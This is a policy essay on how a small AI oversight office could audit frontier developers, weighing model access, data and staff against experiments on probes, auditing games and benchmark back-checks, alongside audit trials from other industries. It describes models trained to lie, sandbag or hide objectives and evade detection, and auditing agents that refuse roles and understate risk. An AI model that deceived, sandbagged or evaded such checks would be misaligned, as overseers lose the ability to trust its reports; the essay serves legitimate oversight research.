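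Most of the debate about AI audits has been only about what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, it can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators today have only black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses an external regulator as its standard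 example of an investigator with black-box access.

### How the experiment works

Goyal, Cen and Ho replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one audit task. They trained the probe on examples with known answers, such as replies labelled as honest or lies, then tested it on examples they had held back.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's confidence in that answer or, for a language model, the probabilities it gave to the words of its reply. A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers, and further levels added the activations of these layers one at a time, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input. The researchers measured data by the number of queries the auditor could make to each model, and compute by the number of adjustable parameters in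 the probe. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices.

Compute in this sense covers much less than the computing power an oversight body has to pay for. Even the largest probes for language models had only about 30,000 parameters for each level of access, while the models they examined had between 24 and 72 billion. The measure also excludes the compute needed to run the audited model. Even if a larger probe makes little difference in this experiment, an office may still need computing power.

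### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of loan applications from men and 45 per cent from women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and let the probe make 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

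More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs gains little from access to the internals.

An office could do this without a probe. If a classifier approves about half of each group, comparing 50 answers per group estimates the difference in approval rates with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and using 5,000 answers per group reduces that to one point. Benchmark scores and refusal rates are also averages over outputs, so an office with a fixed budget should probably spend it on more queries for those too, although Goyal and colleagues did not test them.

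Internals mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In the second task, the auditor sends a query and the developer secretly returns the model's answer to a different input. For example, a lender might hide that its model rejects an applicant by reporting the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. The probe was used to test whether an answer belonged to the query.

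The researchers scored this task by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that received only the final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Both yes and no are plausible answers for almost any applicant, so an auditor would have to reconstruct the model to know which one was right.

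Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the confidence score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, but the average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

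The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the original. Without this matching, the substitutes had unusually low confidence scores, and a probe that received these scores detected the swaps almost perfectly. Black-box access plus confidence scores may therefore be enough to catch a careless developer but not a careful one.

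A more determined developer could also falsify the activations. In the experiment, the fake answers came with real activations from the substitute input, so there was a mismatch for the probe to find. An auditor who receives activations through the developer's own interface can't be sure they are real. If the model is on public sale, an office can more easily check the answers by sending the same questions from an ordinary customer account and comparing the results.

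### Lies by language models

The third task used four language models whose developers publish the weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model, but not the probe, also received a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been instructed to deceive and answered correctly about the same statement when not instructed to deceive.

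The table gives the average AUROC across the models. The last column is a conversion that does not appear in the paper. It assumes that the probe's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the auditor accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of honest replies.

| What the auditor has | AUROC | Lies caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, reply text only | 0.70 | 18 |
| 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 0.86 | 45 |
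| 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities | 0.90 | 57 |
| 100 transcripts with one internal layer | 0.92 | 63 |
| 3,000 transcripts with one internal layer | 0.98 | 90 |
| 3,000 transcripts with all the layers used, tested on new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 15 |

Access to a single internal layer improved results more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that runs on an ordinary computer, did about as well as the best probes in almost all cases, so an oversight body would need little computing power or specialist skill for this part of the work.

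An oversight body would still need staff to check the replies that a lie detector flags. If it screened 10,000 replies and 1 per cent were lies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 90 of the 100 lies but also flag about 495 honest replies, leaving staff with about 585 to check.

The last row of the table matters most to an oversight body because it won't know in advance what kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on three kinds of lie left out of the probes' training. The model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question after the user had announced a harmful purpose, deliberately chose the wrong option in a hazardous question, or misdescribed its own character. Average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-option lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

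More access or data sometimes made detection worse. On the wrong-option lies, the Llama probe scored 0.57 with word probabilities but 0.49 with full access to the layers. Increasing the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on new kinds of lie at every internal layer, by 0.015 to 0.028. The researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent from many real lies. An office that relied on the 0.98 score could declare a model honest after ruling out only one kind of lie.

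### Exchange rates between resources

Goyal and colleagues say two resources have an exchange rate if an auditor can use less of one and more of the other and still get the same result. Their detailed figures for the language models allow a rough calculation of this rate. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave about the same AUROC as 100 transcripts with one internal layer, so the layer was worth about ten times as much data. On Gemma, it was worth about thirty times as much. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts could not make up for the missing layer.

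Refusing an oversight body access hinders it more in checking some claims than others. The body can still check an average over outputs by buying more queries. It can also recover part of what it loses in lie detection, though how much depends on the model. But if it suspects the developer of swapping answers and sees only final predictions, more queries and computing power will not help. An office with limited bargaining power should therefore use that power to establish that the answers it receives come from the model it is supposed to be testing.

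An oversight body with few staff but access to one internal layer of a model could train a better lie detector on 100 labelled transcripts than it could on 3,000 without that access, which would save most of the work of producing and labelling examples. One layer would usually be enough, and a developer may find that request easier to accept than a demand for full access. Mistral is the exception, because its deeper layers also helped. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may not suit another.

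These trade-offs between access, data and computing power may not hold for a frontier model. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used open-weight models and short replies from a benchmark. The researchers also knew the right answer in every case. They trained the probe for swapped answers on about 1,050 models with labelled fakes, and no oversight body has a comparable set for frontier systems. They did not vary staff time, so the experiment does not show how many evaluators access to one internal layer would replace.

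Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, doubt that such trades are possible in general. They write that access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor without access to the model's internals may find it very hard to detect one, even with the full training data.

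The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Charnock and colleagues also describe ways in which one resource can partly replace another. For example, a company that can't give evaluators more time could show them word probabilities, so that they need fewer samples to reach a reliable result. And in Goyal and colleagues' own experiment, no amount of data could replace access when the answers were swapped. Whether one resource can replace another seems to depend on whether the outputs contain any trace of what the auditor is looking for.

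Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators usually need extra time to make use of deeper access. This matters more to a small office, which gains little from the right to inspect activations if nobody is free to study them.

### The case for and against white-box access

The best-known evidence for white-box access comes from an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, its success doesn't show how much each one helped.

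Later experiments have been less favourable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a harder game. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. One team trained five models. Some sandbagged, and the rest were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which ones sandbagged.

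The auditors had 160 person-hours for their first attempt, which is a week's work for four people. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the models' activations, but they could not train the models. They misjudged most of the models and wrongly flagged all the harmless decoys. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the decoys' odd behavior caused false alarms, and the team found the results hard to interpret.

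The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This was the most useful technique in the game, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still got most of its verdicts wrong. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, and that deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident.

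Two broader comparisons also suggest that access to a model's internals helps auditors only modestly. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that white-box probes for deception were only slightly better than black-box ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one Llama model with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them all not to confess. They then gave an AI agent different tools and recorded how often it identified the behaviour.

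With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the same models, the best black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

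This is weaker evidence against white-box access than it first appears. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. A skilled person might do more with the same access to the model's internals. The successful black-box tools also require more access than a customer's chat window provides, because the auditor must be able to send raw text to the model.

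Developers have reasons to resist giving evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and could use deeper access to recover some of its parameters or even its weights. Leaked details of how to get past the safeguards could help attackers, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry trade secrets from one to another. Supporting evaluators also takes up staff time at the company.

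Most of these risks look manageable. An evaluator can test a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls "de facto white-box" access. Companies can also issue temporary accounts, log everything the evaluator does, and use confidentiality agreements. Some more advanced methods would let evaluators run tests without seeing confidential material, but they are still too slow or cumbersome for the largest models.

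Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies, evaluators and officials can at least specify the access they are asking for. They match these levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Suggested use |
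|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the model's written reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 ("state of the art") | Grey-box, adding word probabilities, further training and the responses of safety filters | Substantial | At least 20 working days | Large gains in capability |
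| AL3 ("more innovative") | White-box, adding full activations and direct tests of the filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

They consider AL2 clearly within reach for developers today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. Taylor and colleagues' auditors also had about a week for their first attempt, but had to divide it among five models.

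AL2 looks like the better target for a small office. It lets evaluators train the model, which was the technique that worked best against sandbagging, and it avoids the hardest arguments about trade secrets. The larger bodies would also have enough staff for it. If four evaluators spent 20 working days on each model, and eight developers each released three major models a year, the work would take 1,920 person-days, or about nine full-time staff. That is a quarter of the EU's supervisory unit, but the estimate excludes work on safeguards, procedures and incidents, and on models that change after the evaluators have finished.

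### Auditing agents and staff time

An office could do much more with the same staff if AI agents took over part of the auditing. Several tools for this already exist. One of them, Petri, uses an AI model to invent scenarios, hold long conversations with the audited model and simulate the tools that model might use. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Marks and colleagues also built auditing agents, which helped test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release.

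In AuditBench, the agent did the whole investigation without human help. It questioned the model, chose how to use its tools and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so an agent using a stronger model would probably do better. Agents can repeat an investigation many times at little cost, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

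But the 58 per cent success rate measures only part of an auditor's job. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, and in a real audit somebody would have to find out which one. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the rate doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none, which is where Taylor and colleagues' human auditors did worst. The agent also struggled most with models that had learned their behaviour from examples and been trained hard not to disclose it. These models are probably closer to what an office would face if a developer had something to hide.

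Automated auditors can also fail without anyone noticing. *ANCHOR* examines whether AI agents will help a malicious user cause serious harm, which requires the auditor to play that user convincingly. It reports that existing auditing models either refuse the role or fail to get the agent to do harmful work, so they understate the risk. An official who sees only a low score can't tell whether the agent's safeguards worked or the auditor never made a serious attempt. Staff would have to read at least a sample of the transcripts to find out.

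These experiments do not show that automated auditing can replace staff time, because they measure whether an agent finds something researchers have planted, not how many hours an office saves by using the agent. Researchers could measure the saving by giving two human teams the same unfamiliar models, some with nothing planted in them, and letting only one team use agents. They would then compare the teams' hours and mistakes, including false accusations. Until an office has such results, it can use agents to search more widely than its staff could, but it should treat their findings as leads for a person to check and should not treat an agent's clean report as evidence that a developer's claim is true.

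## Trials and records of auditing in other industries

The auditors in these experiments wanted to find the flaw. In an ordinary market, an auditor may have reasons not to, because the audited company pays the auditor and can hire another one next year. There seem to be no field trials of this problem with AI companies, but economists have run large ones with factories and taxpayers. Some trials added visits or warnings, and others looked at who supplies the inspector's information, which is the choice an oversight body with few staff faces.

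### Who pays the auditor

The pollution control board of Gujarat, India, regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant itself chooses and pays. The auditors are supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the plant's air and water emissions, and report the results to the board. As safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant more than three years running, and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

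Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system and randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges visited the plants unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not the date. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured against the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

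Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning of this. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of it, and the approximate figures are the old system's average minus the reform's estimated effect.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
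| Back-checks of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for particles, while back-checks showed that 59 per cent were over it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. A run of AI safety scores just inside a developer's own danger threshold would warrant further checking for the same reason.

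Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new system, where their income did not depend on pleasing the plant. The board therefore did not need to find better auditors to get more truthful reports.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the board enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases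 where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 50 per cent over. Better information changed conduct where plants expected the board to act on it, so it may achieve less for oversight bodies that cannot penalise anyone.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, but it began for all the auditors at once, so something else could have contributed to the rise. There is also good reason to think the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the plant. If auditors faced back-checks but still had to win clients, they would profit from a reputation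 for leniency. An AI office that copied only the central fund might gain very little.

The whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers very tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300 per plant. It did not reduce the share of plants that filed no audit, which was roughly three in ten under either system.

### More visits, or better-chosen ones

The same four economists also tested the obvious alternative, which is to send more inspectors. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the set-up. Of 960 high-polluting plants in Gujarat, 481 got a guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a two in three chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which of these plants received the additional visits. To find the people, it assigned recently retired staff to the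 work, and visits roughly doubled from two to four a year, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of this kind. (AI is too young to have many retired inspectors.)

Inspectors cited the treated plants for more violations. But the economists reported in a 2014 working paper on the trial that the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and that average pollution did not fall significantly.

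The likely reason is that the board was already concentrating its ordinary visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that those plants might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Visits added at random therefore went mostly to plants that the board had some reason to leave alone. In simulations based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. That estimate depends on their model of how plants and the board behave, so it is weaker evidence than the trial itself.

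Despite this result, the reasons from economic theory for making some audits random still apply. An inspector who visits only suspect firms learns nothing about the others, and Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution even though it targeted aggressively. They conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further. A small office could sensibly spend most of its time where it has grounds for suspicion and use a few random checks to test whether its suspicions are accurate. With only eight developers, it would need this judgement more for choosing which of a company's many claims to test than for choosing companies.

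The two Gujarat trials suggest that changing auditors' incentives had a larger effect than doubling inspectors' visits, but nobody has compared the two directly. The trials covered overlapping but different sets of plants, and the audit reform also raised auditors' pay to nearly twice the going rate.

### A second source of information

Tax offices can also save on visits by getting the same fact from someone who has no reason to lie about it. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

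Employers, banks and other third parties also report much of a Danish taxpayer's income to the tax office. According to the 2010 working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of this income but on 37 per cent of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so overall evasion works out at about 2 per cent. Nearly seven eighths of the evasion was in the remaining 5 per cent of income, so an inspector could check only that income and still cover most of the evasion.

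People were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in more than their paperwork, and some may be more willing to cheat. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the working paper, nevertheless attributes the low overall evasion rate mainly to third-party reporting and much less to moral reluctance to cheat.

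The randomised part of the study also supports ordinary audits. Kleven and colleagues found that self-reported income rose substantially after an audit, apparently because people now thought they were more likely to be caught. The letters also raised reported income, and the effect was larger when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This is field evidence for the earlier advice that an office should announce its audit rate.

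A business customer can also serve as a second source, though it is less detached than a bank. In a value added tax, a firm charges tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has paid to its suppliers. Business customers therefore want receipts, which create a record of the supplier's sales. This paper trail ends at the final consumer, who has nothing to deduct. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports two randomised experiments on these trails with more than 400,000 Chilean firms. Letters announcing closer monitoring had less effect on sales that left a paper trail, presumably because the trail already deterred evasion. When the tax authority warned suspected evaders of an audit, their suppliers also began to pay more tax. One warning thus affected several firms, but only because the authority was ready to follow it up.

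The Danish and Chilean results are probably the most attractive of the four for a small inspectorate, because it gets the second report without making a visit. But developers are the only source for most facts about themselves. Data-centre companies and the victims of break-ins hold some records, although some developers own their data centres and others have a cloud company as an investor. If a company claims that it ran a certain safety test in March, usually no outsider has a record of it. An AI office could try to create such records, for example by having an outside evaluator countersign the test when it takes place.

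### How a small team caught Volkswagen

An outsider can also produce the second source by measuring the product. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. American regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The engineers instead put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

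The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty test equipment was an unlikely explanation. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a Californian laboratory.

The engineers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of fraud, because they could see that the figures disagreed but not why. Regulators took another 16 months to find out. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator then tested the cars again and still found excessive emissions. The company admitted the cause only when the federal and Californian authorities threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesel models. Its software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls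 fully on only during the test.

A few engineers with a small budget exposed a false performance claim that had survived years of official testing, but only public bodies with legal powers were able to get an explanation. The engineers could start because they could get the cars without asking Volkswagen and drive them in ways the company had not prepared for. They also had a legal limit in grams per mile and an accepted instrument for measuring emissions.

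Outsiders can buy access to many AI models as easily as they can get a car to test. This access is less secure than having the car, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers. The developer can see the questions, may recognise the tester's account, and can replace the model overnight. A model with published weights is more like the car, since testers can run their own copy for as long as they like. Outsiders cannot use either method to test models that a company uses only internally.

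### How nine industries divide the work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, approached the question of staffing from existing practice. They compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American:

- certification of civil aircraft
- authorisation of radio devices
- approval of medical software
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
- cybersecurity in the power grid
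- cybersecurity at government contractors
- audits of companies' annual reports
- risk monitoring of financial securities
- audits of large online platforms in the EU

For each one, they scored how severe and uncertain the risks were, how costly compliance was to verify, how sensitive the information was, and how concentrated the market was. They then asked who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

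Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high. In aviation, they take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and do little harm, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises them. Stein and colleagues propose a similar split for AI audits. A public body, or experts it appoints, would run the tests that involve critical risks and need access beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company procedures, security and standard benchmarks.

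On this basis they estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States could need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing alone. They assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. With a dozen auditors each, three threats would occupy the EU's entire supervisory unit of about 36 people. Many of the staff would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70 per cent of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

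The estimate deserves less weight than the Gujarat results. Stein and colleagues scaled other agencies' staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024, and they concede that an industry's size may have little to do with how many audits it needs. They also did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked. A public body may be heavily involved in an industry for historical or political reasons and still do the job badly. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that where governments have taken on comparable risks themselves, they have hired far more people than any AI office now has.

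### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues think the core problem in Gujarat, a conflict of interest, exists in every market for third-party audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for a developer again has the same reason as a Gujarati auditor to find that everything is in order, so it also matters who pays AI evaluators.

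An AI model is easier to back-check than a factory in one respect. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so a reading taken ten days later may differ even if the first auditor was honest. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested. A second evaluator can then repeat the same test as many times as needed to average out the randomness in the model's answers.

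Back-checks would also need few staff because there are few firms. By the earlier estimate, testing eight developers' major models takes 24 evaluations a year and about nine full-time staff. If appointed private evaluators did this work and the office repeated five of the 24 evaluations at random, the office would need about two staff. If seven of the 24 reports were false, close to the share of false readings in Gujarat, the office would have an 85 per cent chance of detecting at least one, but only about a one in five chance of detecting any particular one. This assumes that a back-check always recognises a false report.

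That assumption is the weakest part of the case for copying Gujarat. Its auditors measured milligrams of dust per cubic metre against a limit of 150, using the same standard methods as the colleges that checked them. AI has no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards hold. Two competent teams can attack the same safeguard for a month and get different results because one thought of a better method. A gap between an audit and a back-check would then be poor evidence of dishonesty. Paying for accuracy could even do harm, because Gujarat's auditors were paid more for matching the back-check. Evaluators paid this way would have reason to copy the checkers' methods, but an oversight body needs some of them to try things the checkers have not thought of.

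Gujarat also had institutions that frontier AI lacks. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked at the trial's plants each year, and the colleges that checked them could not compete for their clients. With a lottery among only three or four AI evaluators, each would depend on the same few developers, and its staff might hope for jobs there. Duflo and colleagues mention that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an AI evaluator surely does, but these would give the developer more time to win the evaluator over.

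Secrecy and the speed of development make back-checks harder. A back-checker needs the same access as the first evaluator, so the developer must admit two outside teams. If the developer has since changed the model and kept no copy of the tested version, the back-checker cannot repeat the evaluation. An office could ask developers to preserve every version that an evaluator has tested, but it would need legal powers to require this.

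The back-check seems worth copying for claims about performance, where both teams can run the same fixed test on the same preserved model. It is much weaker for claims about safeguards until someone knows how much honest evaluators disagree. An office could find that out fairly cheaply by giving several teams the same preserved model, with the same access and time, before any money or penalty depends on the result. It could then use the spread of their answers to judge how far two results must differ before the difference suggests a false report.

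## Shared benchmarks as a check on reported performance

A shared benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that evaluators apply to every developer's model, so an oversight body can use one for a back-check. The body runs the benchmark itself and compares its score with the developer's.

### How a check works

Suppose a developer announces that its new model solves 90 per cent of the tasks in a programming benchmark. The office first chooses its own tasks and scoring rule and commits to both before it sees any results, because it could otherwise drift towards tasks that confirm what it already suspects. It also fixes the harness and the budget, including how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model may use.

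At least some of the tasks should be kept unpublished, because developers train models on text from the internet, which can include public benchmarks. These held-out tasks must be about as hard as the public ones, or their difficulty could explain a lower score. An office can check this by running several developers' models on both sets. If all the models score about five points lower on the held-out tasks, those tasks are probably harder. If one model drops by fifteen points while the others drop by about five, its developer has probably trained it on some of the public tasks.

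The office then runs the model. Before trusting its results, it should reproduce at least one of the developer's published scores, because a mistake in its own setup would also produce a low score.

CAISI did most of this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It committed in advance to a suite of benchmarks, including two held-out sets, and ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had installed the model correctly.

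DeepSeek's figures indicated that its V4 model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's indicated that it performed like one released eight months earlier. V4 scored 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. V4 scored 44 per cent on that test and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

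DeepSeek's V4 did worse on tests that the company's report left out, some of which DeepSeek could not have reported because CAISI keeps them private. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of publishing a false score. An office that only reran the tests in DeepSeek's report might have confirmed every score and still overestimated the model.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to combine many tests into one comparison. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of results. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus's odds of solving any given task were about three times V4's.

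A single overall score can hide differences between a model's abilities. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model other than GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but in hacking it matched one from February 2026. An oversight body worried about one danger should check the scores for that danger separately.

### How many items a check needs

A model that can really solve 80 per cent of such tasks will sometimes get 90 per cent of a short test right by luck. A model that its developer has described honestly will sometimes fall short. The office therefore has to decide how often it is prepared to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of doubting a true claim and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a false one. If the developer claims a score of p₀ and the true score is p₁, the number of items it needs is approximately

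n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 and 80 per cent probabilities. For a claim of 90 per cent and a true score of 80, the formula gives ((0.494 + 0.337)/0.1)², or about 70 items. With 70 items, the office would expect 63 correct answers if the claim were true and would doubt the claim at 58 or fewer.

| True score when the developer claims 90% | Items needed | Existing test of roughly this size |
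|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks) |
| 85% | about 250 | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
| 87% | about 670 | AutomationBench, private set (657 tasks) |
| 89% | about 5,700 | – |

Halving the gap between the true and claimed scores roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. Scores near the middle of the scale also vary more by chance, so telling a true 50 per cent from a claimed 60 takes about 150 items instead of 70.

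The formula treats the developer's figure as exact. If the developer also measured its 90 per cent on a limited sample of tasks, the developer and the oversight body each need about 160 tasks to detect the ten-point gap. Running the same 70 tasks several times helps less than adding new ones, because repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in which tasks were selected.

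An office that checks many claims will also raise some false alarms. If it tests 24 major models a year (the earlier estimate for eight developers), it has a 71 per cent chance of doubting at least one claim even if every developer is honest. After a first failure, the office should therefore run a second test on fresh items before anyone accuses the developer.

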